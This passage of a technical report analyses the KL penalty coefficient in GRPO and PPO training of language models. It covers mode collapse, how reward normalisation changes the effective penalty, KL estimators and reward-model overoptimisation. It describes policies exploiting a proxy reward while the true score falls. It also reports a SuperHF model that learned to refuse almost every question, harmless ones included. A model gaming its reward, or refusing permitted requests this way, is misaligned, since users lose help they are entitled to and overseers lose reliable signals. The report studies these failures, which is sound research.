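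So the restriction to bigrams can explain a fall from 2.0 nats to about 1.1, but not the fall to 0.04. In the filtered reference, (0,0,0) has about 33% of the probability, and the three sequences that repeat one token have about 51% between them. Multiplying by the success rate of 0.35 gives reference probabilities of about 0.115 and 0.18. A policy that always outputs (0,0,0) is therefore about 2.2 nats from the reference, while a policy that outputs all three repeated-token sequences in the reference's proportions is only 1.7 nats away. A bigram model can represent both policies. Both are always correct, so the three-sequence policy, which is closer to the reference, has the higher J at every positive beta (0.83 against 0.78 at beta = 0.1). Gradient ascent ended very close to this better policy at beta = 0.2, but near the worse one at beta = 0.1.

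Another of Dymetman's results supports the same conclusion. He gave the policy access to both earlier tokens, so it could represent the target exactly, and started it from the reference. It still collapsed at small beta. When he started from a policy already trained at a moderate beta, the collapse was substantially weaker, though he gives no figures. He attributes the collapse to the steep early gains in success, which move the policy towards a single output before the penalty has much effect.

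### Why gradient ascent favours common answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe this process with an equation. They treat a prompt as a choice among a few correct and a few incorrect modes, each with its own adjustable score, and calculate the average effect of many small GRPO updates without a KL penalty. If y_j is mode j's share of the correct probability, then

rate of change of y_j = κ · y_j · (y_j − Σ y_i²)

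where κ is positive as long as the checker accepts correct outputs more often than incorrect ones. A mode gains share only if its current share exceeds the sum of all the squared shares. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The first mode grows and the other two shrink, although all three earn the same reward. The policy samples the common mode more often, so training reinforces it more often. Unless there is an exact tie at the start, one correct mode ends up with everything.

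In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) state a similar result for a model that first picks a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer. They say that without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that had the highest initial probability.

When beta = 0, the objective scores all correct answers equally, so training favors the most common one only because of how gradient ascent updates the policy. If a model starts out writing nine coordinate proofs for every trigonometric one, the equation predicts that the trigonometric proofs will disappear.

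### GRPO with each round solved exactly

The picture changes if each round of training finds its best policy exactly. The standard deviation in GRPO's advantage is √(s(1 − s)) for a success rate s. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, leaves out clipping, assumes an unrestricted policy, and derives how the success rate changes from one round to the next:

new odds of success = reference odds · exp(1 / (beta · √(s(1 − s))))

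Here s is the success rate after the previous round. (A small constant under the root, omitted here, prevents division by zero.) A fixed point is a success rate that the formula leaves unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above the reference's success rate. There can be several, and he guarantees convergence to a given one only if beta is large enough and the initial success rate is close to it.

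Suppose the reference succeeds half the time and beta is 2. The success rate rises to 73% after one round and 76% after two, then settles between 76% and 77%. The ordinary target policy at the same beta has a success rate of 62%. If beta is below about 1.5, the only fixed point for this prompt is virtually 100%. At a beta of 0.1, the predicted success rate is therefore close to 100% on any prompt that the reference solves reasonably often.

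Mroueh used that value to train a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, and its average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate reached 100% on some problems, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those the reference model never solved. The gap between measured and predicted success rates shrank during training and then leveled off, which he attributes to computational and statistical errors. He tested only one beta, so the experiment can't show whether the fixed point depends on beta as the formula predicts.

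Mroueh's formula multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so the odds between two correct proofs stay the same in every round, at any positive beta. Rad and colleagues studied the same algorithm but found that the most common mode ends up with all the probability. They followed small gradient steps with no penalty, while Mroueh solved each penalised round exactly. Training can therefore lose modes when it proceeds by gradient steps and the penalty is too weak to reverse the drift towards the most common answer.

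### How a positive beta can coexist with collapse

Rad and colleagues find that adding a KL penalty to their equations gives an interior equilibrium for any positive beta. The total probability of incorrect modes settles at a single value strictly between 0 and 1, from any starting point in that range. This holds even when the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Without the penalty, such a checker would drive accuracy to zero.

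An equilibrium above zero can still be very low. With a misleading checker, a reference that is right half the time, and a beta one thousandth as strong as the reward's pull, the paper's equation gives a success rate of about 0.5%. The experiments all used beta = 0, so they don't test the equilibrium, but they do support the claim about misleading checkers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems improved from about 13% to 20.8% with a clean checker, but fell to 0.16% with one that accepted 60% of wrong programs and 50% of right ones.

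The theorem also covers only the split between correct and incorrect outputs. It holds the shares within each group fixed, so a policy that writes the same correct proof 99% of the time and makes errors otherwise is still an interior equilibrium. Rad and colleagues show in an appendix that the full reverse KL pulls the shares of correct modes back towards their values in the reference policy, but this pull is proportional to beta, so it takes a long time to have any effect when beta is small.

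The speed of recovery can be calculated for a simple case. A prompt has two correct answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and early training has reduced the probability of one to 0.001. The target policy gives each answer a probability of one half at every beta. If the policy has one adjustable score per answer and uses Dymetman's learning rate of 0.1, the rare answer's log odds initially recover by one nat per 7,000 steps at beta = 0.1. At beta = 0.01, they recover by one nat per 70,000 steps, whereas Dymetman's runs lasted 8,000 steps.

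This probably explains the collapse of his less restricted model. When a model can represent every distribution over the outputs, the gradient of J is exactly zero only at the target policy. Training therefore becomes extremely slow at the collapsed policy, but a long enough run should eventually leave it. So it can be true that any positive beta prevents total collapse if training runs to its end, even though a small beta drives collapse in runs of ordinary length.

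Cheng and colleagues prove that the policy approaches a filtered version of the base model as beta goes to zero. Their proof assumes the same order, with training converging at each beta before beta is lowered. A finite run at a tiny beta may look much more like their case without a penalty.

### Prompts outside the training set

A model can reach its target on every training prompt and still lose strategies on other prompts, because all prompts share one network. Cheng and colleagues represent each prompt by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and assume that the features of different training prompts don't overlap. A new prompt's features may overlap with those of several training prompts. A strategy's support is the new prompt's total overlap with the training prompts on which that strategy is valid. As beta approaches zero, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support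 on the new prompt, in the same proportions as in the base model.

Suppose a new problem overlaps by one third with each of three training problems. Strategy A is valid on all three and strategy B on two. Training preserves B on the two problems where it works, but on the new problem A has more support and B disappears. If only B solves the new problem, the model can no longer solve it. If a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer, their formula multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(1/(3 · beta)). This factor is about 28 at beta = 0.1 and about 3 × 10¹⁴ at beta = 0.01, so a larger beta does protect diversity here, even with a binary reward.

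This is another possible cause of the fall in pass@k that Yue and colleagues measured. The target policy for a binary reward cannot cause such a fall on training prompts, but benchmark problems are usually not training prompts. Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss. For example, if 10% of a benchmark's problems lose every valid strategy, and the base model's success rate is below about 0.4% on at most 2.5% of the benchmark's problems, pass@1024 falls by more than 5 percentage points. Coverage can also grow when training favours a valid strategy that the base model rarely used.

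### From three tokens to long answers

The bigram policy can memorise an output with a small KL divergence from the reference because the output is only three tokens long. In a language model the divergence is far larger. Suppose a correct proof has 500 tokens and the reference's uncertainty averages 0.3 nats per token. A policy that always writes this proof has a KL divergence of 150 nats from the reference. If the reference succeeds half the time, a diverse policy with 10% errors has a higher J than the memorised proof when beta is above about 0.0007.

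A policy that settles on one method but still varies the wording stays much closer to the reference than one that also fixes the wording. If the method accounts for a tenth of the reference's correct proofs, a policy that always writes a correct proof by that method is about 3 nats away, and it overtakes the diverse policy once beta is below about 0.04. Applied to long answers, Dymetman's argument therefore predicts that a policy will lose variety in method well before it loses variety in wording. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a 14-billion-parameter model used fewer strategies per question after training.

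These thresholds are only as reliable as the assumed numbers, and a 27-sequence problem doesn't show how closely a large network can approximate its filtered reference. The bigram model is also at an unusual disadvantage because it can't look back two tokens as its reference can. A language model normally has the same architecture as its reference and starts as an exact copy.

Dymetman's calculations use exact gradients, which include every sequence at every step, however rare, but a real run learns only from the outputs it samples. If the policy uses a correct method 1% of the time, that method appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting random changes to genetic drift, in which a small population can lose a trait by chance. They calculate that the typical size of these changes is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

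## How PPO and GRPO change the ratio of reward to penalty

The formulas so far assume that the optimiser receives the reward and the penalty at their stated scales, but training code often rescales only one of them. Dividing the reward by c and leaving the penalty alone multiplies the effective beta by c, so two runs with the same configured beta can differ in effective beta by a factor of ten or more.

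### PPO: the penalty inside the reward

PPO code for learned rewards usually follows Ziegler and colleagues and puts the KL penalty in the reward. The reward for each token is −beta · log(π/π_ref), and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. PPO computes the advantages from these rewards, so they contain both the score and the penalty.

Many implementations then normalise the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, typically over a whole batch (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). This changes the size of the update but not the ratio of reward to penalty. If the standard deviation is 2 and beta is 0.1, a score difference of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and the penalty per nat shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05, so a nat still offsets a tenth of a point of reward.

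Normalising the score before adding the penalty changes the ratio of reward to penalty. If the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 3, dividing by it turns a beta of 0.1 into an effective beta of 0.3. This can be useful because the same beta then behaves similarly with reward models whose scores have different spreads. But readers need the standard deviation to compare that beta with one from a run on raw scores.

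### GRPO: only the reward is divided

GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards and leaves the penalty in the loss, where the division doesn't reach it. For one prompt, the average update follows the gradient

(1/σ) · ∇E[r] − beta · ∇KL = (1/σ) · (∇E[r] − beta · σ · ∇KL)

The bracket on the right is the gradient of J with beta · σ in place of beta, so the effective beta is beta · σ. The factor 1/σ outside the bracket only scales this prompt's contribution to the update. Subtracting the group's mean does not change the effective beta. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), which leaves the KL penalty aside, also identifies division by σ as the step that changes the objective. This result is a first-order description of a small update, before clipping has any effect, with σ treated as a constant. As the policy changes, σ changes,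 and so does the effective beta.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)) for a very large group. In a small group, σ is a noisy estimate, and the average reward gradient is E[σ]/(p(1 − p)) times its raw size. The last column below uses this formula.

| Success rate | Effective beta, very large group | Effective beta, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 beta | 0.52 beta |
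| 20% or 80% | 0.40 beta | 0.43 beta |
| 5% or 95% | 0.22 beta | 0.31 beta |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 beta | 0.27 beta |

The columns differ at very low and very high success rates because many groups there contain only answers with the same reward. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. Their advantages are all zero, so only the penalty affects the update. In the other groups σ is at least 0.24, which limits how much dividing by σ can amplify the reward. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the largest amplification at nearly 3 for groups of 8 and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. The usual formula, beta · √(p(1 − p)), therefore overstates the effect of this division on very hard and very easy prompts unless the groups are large.

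*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that GRPO in effect maximises 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of a prompt's success rate p, because the slope of 2 · arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Raising p from 10% to 90% increases the raw objective by 0.8 and GRPO's by 1.85, so over that range the penalty has about 0.43 of its nominal weight.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also changes which prompts move the policy furthest from the reference. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates the KL between the starting policy and the target policy when beta is large. With raw rewards, it is about p(1 − p)/(2 · beta²), where p is the prompt's success rate, so it is about 25 times as large for a prompt with a 50% success rate as for one with 1%. With standardised rewards, it is about 1/(2 · beta²) for both.

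### When the scores in a group converge

With a learned reward, σ has no natural floor. Suppose a group of four answers scores 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The standard deviation is 0.011, and GRPO stretches the scores to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. At beta = 0.1 the effective beta is about 0.0011. If the best and the worst of these answers are equally likely under the reference, the target policy at the stated beta favours the best by 1.35 to 1. At the effective beta it favours it by about 4 × 10¹¹ to 1, over a gap of 0.03 that may well be noise in the reward model. (If the scores have a standard deviation above 1, the division works the other way and strengthens the penalty.)

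When only two answers are possible, GRPO's standardisation removes the effect of the size of the reward gap. If the rewards differ by d and the policy gives the better answer a probability q, then σ = d · √(q(1 − q)), so the standardised gap is 1/√(q(1 − q)) for any d. A difference of 0.01 between two scores therefore has the same effect as the difference between right and wrong. At beta = 2, with the two answers equally likely under the reference, the raw objective with d = 0.01 would leave the better answer at 50.1%. GRPO raises it to between 76% and 77%, the fixed point that Mroueh's formula gives for a checker.

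This process can reinforce itself. As the policy concentrates, the answers in a group become more alike and their scores converge, so σ falls. The effective beta falls with it, which lets the policy concentrate further. In the two-answer case, once beta is below about 1.5, this continues until one answer has nearly all the probability. In practice, it stops when all the answers in a group are the same, or when σ becomes comparable to the small constant that implementations add to it, but by then the policy almost never produces the other answer.

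The problem is milder with binary rewards. When a prompt's success rate reaches 99%, the division makes the reward up to ten times as strong relative to the penalty. The penalty then does less to limit the drift towards the most common correct answer.

There is little direct evidence on this. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) comes closest, though it studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With groups of four, dividing by σ moved the predicted fixed point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695. So the division can shift where a real model settles, and a calculation can predict the shift. The experiment doesn't test the feedback loop with an ordinary learned reward.

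### Removing or replacing the division

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which doesn't divide by σ or by answer length. They objected that dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Without that division, the effective beta equals beta on every prompt throughout training.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training", which introduced Dr. GRPO, set beta to 0 in all its experiments, so it didn't test how removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards affects the penalty. It argued that a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, stays reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. A developer who uses a penalty and switches from GRPO to Dr. GRPO without changing beta makes that penalty at least twice as strong relative to a binary reward, and up to ten times as strong on prompts the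 policy solves about 1% or 99% of the time.

*Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a driving planner and not a language model, describes this problem. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so GRPO at least doubles them when it divides by the standard deviation, and developers tune beta with that division in place. Without it, the KL term dominates and suppresses improvement. *Plan-R1* instead divides all rewards by one fixed constant c, which makes the effective beta c · beta everywhere. It claims in the same appendix that c leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That is true of the reward term alone, but when the loss includes a penalty, c changes the optimum, which is why it restores the balance between reward and penalty.

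The planner also shows why a divisor that varies by prompt can be harmful. Rewards vary widely in groups that include a collision and much less in groups of safe drives, which differ only in comfort or speed. GRPO's effective beta is therefore higher when safety is at stake than when only comfort or speed is.

*C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and it keeps the penalty in the loss. If half the prompts have a success rate of 50% and half have 1%, that standard deviation is about 0.36, so the effective beta is 0.36 times beta for every prompt. The effective beta no longer differs between prompts, but it still changes as the model improves.

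GRPO can instead include the penalty in the reward, as PPO does, before dividing by σ. Both are then divided by σ, so the ratio stays at beta. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* objects that this distorts the arcsine objective by an amount that depends on how much the KL varies within the group. A more concrete problem arises when every answer in a group is correct. The combined rewards then differ only through the penalty, and dividing by σ scales those differences to a standard deviation of 1. Beta cancels, so the group produces a full-sized update towards the reference even if beta is 0.0001.

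It is unclear how much any of this affects accuracy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting noisier gradients to reduce bias. In a small ablation with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 for two Dr. GRPO runs and 0.526 for standard GRPO. The gap between the methods is about as large as the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs, and the runs lasted only 80 training steps, which is too short for much collapse to occur.

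### Length averaging

Answers differ in length, and code differs in whether it adds up the token terms of an answer or averages them. In GRPO, each answer contributes

(1/L) · Σ (reward term for token t − beta · KL term for token t)

where L is the number of tokens. Both terms share the divisor, so it cancels from their ratio within an answer. It does change how much each answer counts. With equal advantages, a token in a 200-token answer gets four times the weight of a token in an 800-token one. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. In their comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had levelled off, and Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. They also found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, although PPO's own objective doesn't include it.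 When the penalty sits in the reward, as in PPO, it shares that divisor as well.

The ratio of reward to penalty changes when the two terms are divided by different numbers of tokens. The reward term in *C-GRPO* multiplies the advantage by the log probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens, while beta multiplies a separate per-token KL estimate. If an implementation averages that estimate over a 500-token answer, the effective beta is beta/500, so a setting of 0.1 becomes 0.0002. Averaging the reward term and summing the penalty instead multiplies the effective beta by 500. These factors change the ratio far more than dividing a binary reward by σ does, and they grow or shrink as answers change length during training.

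### The (1 − beta) convention

Some researchers write the objective with weights that add up to 1. In their comparison of human and AI feedback, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, maximise

(1 − beta) · E[r] − beta · KL

Dividing the objective by 1 − beta gives an ordinary KL coefficient of beta/(1 − beta). The paper's beta of 0.05 becomes 0.053, a negligible change, but 0.5 would become 1 and 0.9 would become 9. The rewards are a bigger obstacle to comparison. The paper lists a single beta, but most of its runs use a reward model's score, which has no fixed range, and a variant uses a language model's rating rescaled to between −1 and 1.

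### Estimating the KL from samples

Training code estimates the KL from the outputs it has sampled, and three estimators are in common use. With ρ = π_ref/π for the sampled output, they are

k1 = −log ρ, k2 = ½ (log ρ)², k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

ρ averages 1 over the policy's samples, so adding ρ − 1 to k1 doesn't change its average. The result is k3, which is usually less noisy than k1 and is never negative. k2 is a good approximation when the two policies are close.

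In the two-answer prompt from the start of the report, training raised B's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, which brought the KL to 0.38 nats. At that point, raising B's probability further increases the KL at a rate of 1.79 nats per unit of probability, which is the gradient the penalty should supply.

| Estimator | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average value | Average gradient, in the loss | Average gradient, in the reward |
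|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.69 | 1.10 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.79 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 1.79 | 0.36 |
| k3 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.67 | 0.13 |

Both k1 and k3 estimate the KL correctly, but each gives the wrong gradient when used in the loss, the reward, or both. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains why. Changing the policy affects the estimator's average by changing its value for each output and how often each output appears. The full gradient is the sum of these two effects. Putting the estimator in the loss and differentiating it captures only the change in value, while putting it in the reward treats the value as fixed and captures only the change in frequency.

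The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so k1 adds noise but no penalty when placed in the loss. It gives exactly the right gradient when placed in the reward. The k2 estimator is biased, but its gradient in the loss is correct.

k3 in the loss is the usual choice with GRPO. Its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence averaged over the reference's outputs instead of the policy's. Combined with a reward, it leads to a different target policy, which Tang and Munos give as

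π(y) = beta · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward gap now enters through a fraction and not an exponential. Applying it to the earlier prompt with four answers gives:

| Target policy | A (reward 0) | B (0.8) | C (0.9) | D (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended penalty, beta = 0.1 | 0.02% | 27.8% | 37.8% | 34.3% |
| k3 in the loss, beta = 0.1 | 5.0% | 14.5% | 14.0% | 66.6% |
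| Intended penalty, beta = 0.01 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| k3 in the loss, beta = 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 96.5% |

At the larger beta, k3 in the loss is worse, producing more of the bad answer and concentrating more on D. At the smaller beta, it keeps B and C frequent enough that a user might see them. The odds that GX-Chen and colleagues calculated for a reward gap of 0.1 at beta = 0.001 fall from e¹⁰⁰ to 1 to about 200 to 1.

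This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the pull towards a neglected answer comes from rare samples with very large weights. If the reference gives an answer 50% and the policy gives it 0.1%, the answer turns up once in a thousand samples with a weight of 500, and small batches mostly miss it. Second, the formula applies to a single choice. For text, implementations apply k3 to each token, and Tang and Munos show that the sum of those gradients isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole answers, because it ignores how an early token affects the KL of later ones. Applying k2 token by token also ignores this effect, but k1 in the reward accounts for it, provided each token is penalised for the KL that follows it.

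*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives one corrected version, which multiplies k3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but has a non-zero gradient. Differentiating the product in the loss then also captures the change in how often each token is sampled, which corrects the gradient of each token's KL.

### *A Comedy of Estimators*

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran the most systematic test of these choices in *A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, placing k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. They did not test k2. They tried beta at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each prompt they sampled five answers and used the average reward of the other four as each answer's baseline. They did not divide by σ, so their beta has no hidden factor from that division. They evaluated the models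 on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient for whole answers | Training outcome |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best results |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| k3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable, lower accuracy |

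"Collapse" here means that accuracy dropped sharply during training, not that the policy lost modes. Shah and colleagues attribute it to bias and variance, but the two-answer example suggests a more specific cause. Once the policy has reduced A to 1%, k3 is about 75 when A is sampled and 0.8 when B is. Using k3 in the reward therefore penalizes the policy for returning to an answer that the reference prefers, which drives it further from the reference. k1 is −4.4 for A, so it rewards the policy for returning to that answer.

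With k1 in the loss, training Llama was unstable at every beta except 0.1. Training Qwen was unstable at beta = 1, and the paper's statements about beta = 0.1 conflict. Where training was stable, the results resembled those with no penalty, as the theory predicts.

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. At beta = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In a separate test at beta = 0.1, using either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which also gives a correct gradient, outperformed k3 in the loss.

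Tang and Munos got a less dramatic result when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH at beta = 0.001. Training with k3 in the loss reached about the same reward for a given KL as training with a correct gradient. They suggested that the model had stayed close enough to its reference for the two divergences to be nearly equal. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was initially very different from it, training with k3 in the loss made little progress.

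Tang and Munos compared estimators at equal KL, while Shah and colleagues compared them at equal beta. In the runs by Shah and colleagues, accuracy generally rose as beta fell, so an estimator that restrained the policy less at a given beta would look better for that reason alone. Their case for k1 in the reward as the default is strong on stability but weaker on the size of the accuracy gain.

Their results also don't show that it protects diversity. They measured average accuracy, not pass@k, and the policy's entropy was lower with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. The table of target policies would suggest the same direction at a small beta, although Shah and colleagues say the entropy measurement doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

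They also tested asynchronous training, in which the model learns from answers that an older copy of itself generated. In this setting, none of the four options has a correct gradient. On Countdown, a number puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable at beta = 0.005 with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. When the model trained only on answers from its current version, in a task of predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best.

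### What to report with beta

A value of beta can be interpreted, and compared with another, only alongside these settings:

- the form of the objective, including whether the reward has a weight of 1 or 1 − beta
- the scale of the raw reward: its possible values if a checker supplies it, or the typical spread of scores within a prompt if a model does
- every division or clipping of rewards and advantages, the set it is computed over (group, batch or running average), any constant added to the divisor, and whether it comes before or after the penalty
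- the group size and, if the code divides by the group's standard deviation, how that standard deviation changes during training
- whether the penalty is in the reward, the loss or both
- the KL estimator, and any correction to its gradient
- whether the reward term and the KL term are each summed or averaged over tokens, and by what length
- which model serves as the reference, and whether the run ever replaces it
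- how old the sampled answers are when the model learns from them
- any schedule for beta, and the KL from the reference, in nats per answer, that the run actually reached

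## Experiments with learned reward models

When a policy trains on a learned reward, its score tends to keep rising whether or not its outputs are improving. Measuring how beta affects quality therefore requires a second score that isn't used in training. Human judgement would be best, but comparing several values of beta at many points in training takes a large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

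### A gold reward and its proxies

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. These labels were used to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, was then trained with PPO on a proxy's score alone. The gold model also scored the policy's outputs, but those scores did not affect training.

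As training went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. This pattern is called overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score gained in reinforcement learning with

gain = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. (They write α and β for them, and their β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.) The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen here only for illustration, the gold score peaks at a KL of 20 nats with a gain of 1.79, and it is back where it started at 148 nats. The second KL is e² ≈ 7.4 times the first whatever a and b are. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run whose gold score peaks at step 1,000 would lose the whole gain by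 about step 2,700. The formula can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

The constant a hardly changed with the size of the proxy, but b shrank as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves it from 20 nats to 106. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The location of the peak therefore seems to depend mostly on the reward model, so a developer who replaces the reward model can't assume the old KL budget still applies.

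A KL value that suits one optimization method doesn't carry over to another. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and returns the one that the learned reward model scores highest. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL for the same improvement. Some policy changes unrelated to the reward increase KL without changing either the learned reward model's score or the gold-standard score.

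Retraining the proxy on new comparisons during a run also moves the peak further out. If developers retrain it k times, the formula gives an extra gain of b · d · log k, provided that a and b stay the same from round to round and the distances d add up. The peak then lies k times as far out in d, or k² times as far out in KL. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it, and they expected it to break down when the rounds become very short.

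### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

All the runs so far had beta = 0. In a separate set, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty between runs. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalised run levelled off at some KL, with the same gold score as an unpenalised run passing through that KL. In the illustration above, a run gains 1.79 whether a penalty holds it at 20 nats or someone stops it there without a penalty. They concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping.

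At the same KL, penalised policies scored higher on the proxy with no measurable gain in quality, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider with the penalty than without it. Dymetman's result on the target policy makes the higher proxy score unsurprising, since the penalised optimum has the highest average reward of any policy at its KL. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other runs because of the wider gap.

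They were fairly cautious about this finding because they used mostly default PPO settings and had "some evidence" that the result was particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noted that PPO's clipping already slows the growth of KL from the starting policy, and said they didn't know why this seemed to produce less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

Lambert writes in his book that a higher KL penalty "will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance", though training may need more steps to get there. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' results. The two sources don't disagree about policies trained for the same number of steps, since a more heavily penalised policy has moved less and has had less chance to exploit the reward. They disagree about policies at the same KL. There, Gao and colleagues measured a wider gap between proxy and gold scores with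 a higher penalty, which is the opposite of Lambert's claim if overoptimisation means that gap. If it means a loss of gold score, they measured no effect. Lambert cites no experiment for his claim, so the measurement deserves more weight, but it comes from one set-up, and Gao and colleagues doubted that it would hold under other settings.

Later work on the trade-off between reward and KL doesn't necessarily bear on this dispute. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trained billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and on dialogue, with both PPO and a new algorithm, and varied the penalty coefficient between runs. But it compared the two algorithms with each other, by the reward each attained for a given KL and by having a language model choose between their outputs at each coefficient. Settling the dispute would take runs of one algorithm at several coefficients, compared at equal KL by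 a judge that wasn't used in training. Given the warning about hyperparameters, the runs would also need to be repeated at several learning rates.

Older evidence suggests that raising beta can increase the reward as well as change where a run stops. An appendix to *SuperHF* (2023) reports a sweep of the coefficient in ordinary reinforcement learning from a learned reward, with everything else fixed. The average reward over the last 400 outputs was −2.86 with no penalty and −2.77 at beta = 0.1. It rose to −1.85 at 0.2, then fell to between −2.07 and −2.21 for values from 0.25 to 0.4. The penalty therefore raised the reward by as much as about one point, although in theory it can only lower the reward that the best policy earns. *SuperHF* attributes the poor results at low coefficients to unstable training. The other settings came from the best earlier run, so the sweep probably favours coefficients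 close to the one used there. Still, reducing beta won't necessarily improve a disappointing reward.

The same appendix has a clear case of collapse. The paper's own method replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training, and also uses a KL penalty. With the coefficient at 0, the model answered a question about how an ice cream machine works by saying that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards. It gave the same or nearly the same reply to almost every question meant to provoke harmful output, and to some harmless ones. Refusing was presumably a reliable way to score well on the first kind of question, and the policy carried it over to the second.

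### What a stronger penalty does to diversity

A gold score is an average over outputs, so it can stay high even when a policy has only one way of answering left. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the variety of outputs directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating written summaries and then with PPO on a learned reward, at beta = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries and measured how many distinct word sequences these contained, how much their meanings differed according to a sentence-embedding model, and how often they contradicted one another.

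On the first two measures, the policy trained with PPO was much less varied than the imitation-trained model it started from. On the third, the two did not differ meaningfully. The PPO policy's summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by less. The learned reward can't be the whole cause of this loss of variety across posts, because best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model was at least as varied across posts as the starting model. Best-of-16 sampling also won more comparisons against human-written summaries than the PPO policy did, at a KL of about 1.8 nats from the model it sampled from.

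Kirk and colleagues then tried beta values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, expecting that varying beta might trade quality for diversity. Higher penalties generally gave worse summaries, but the summaries were also less diverse.

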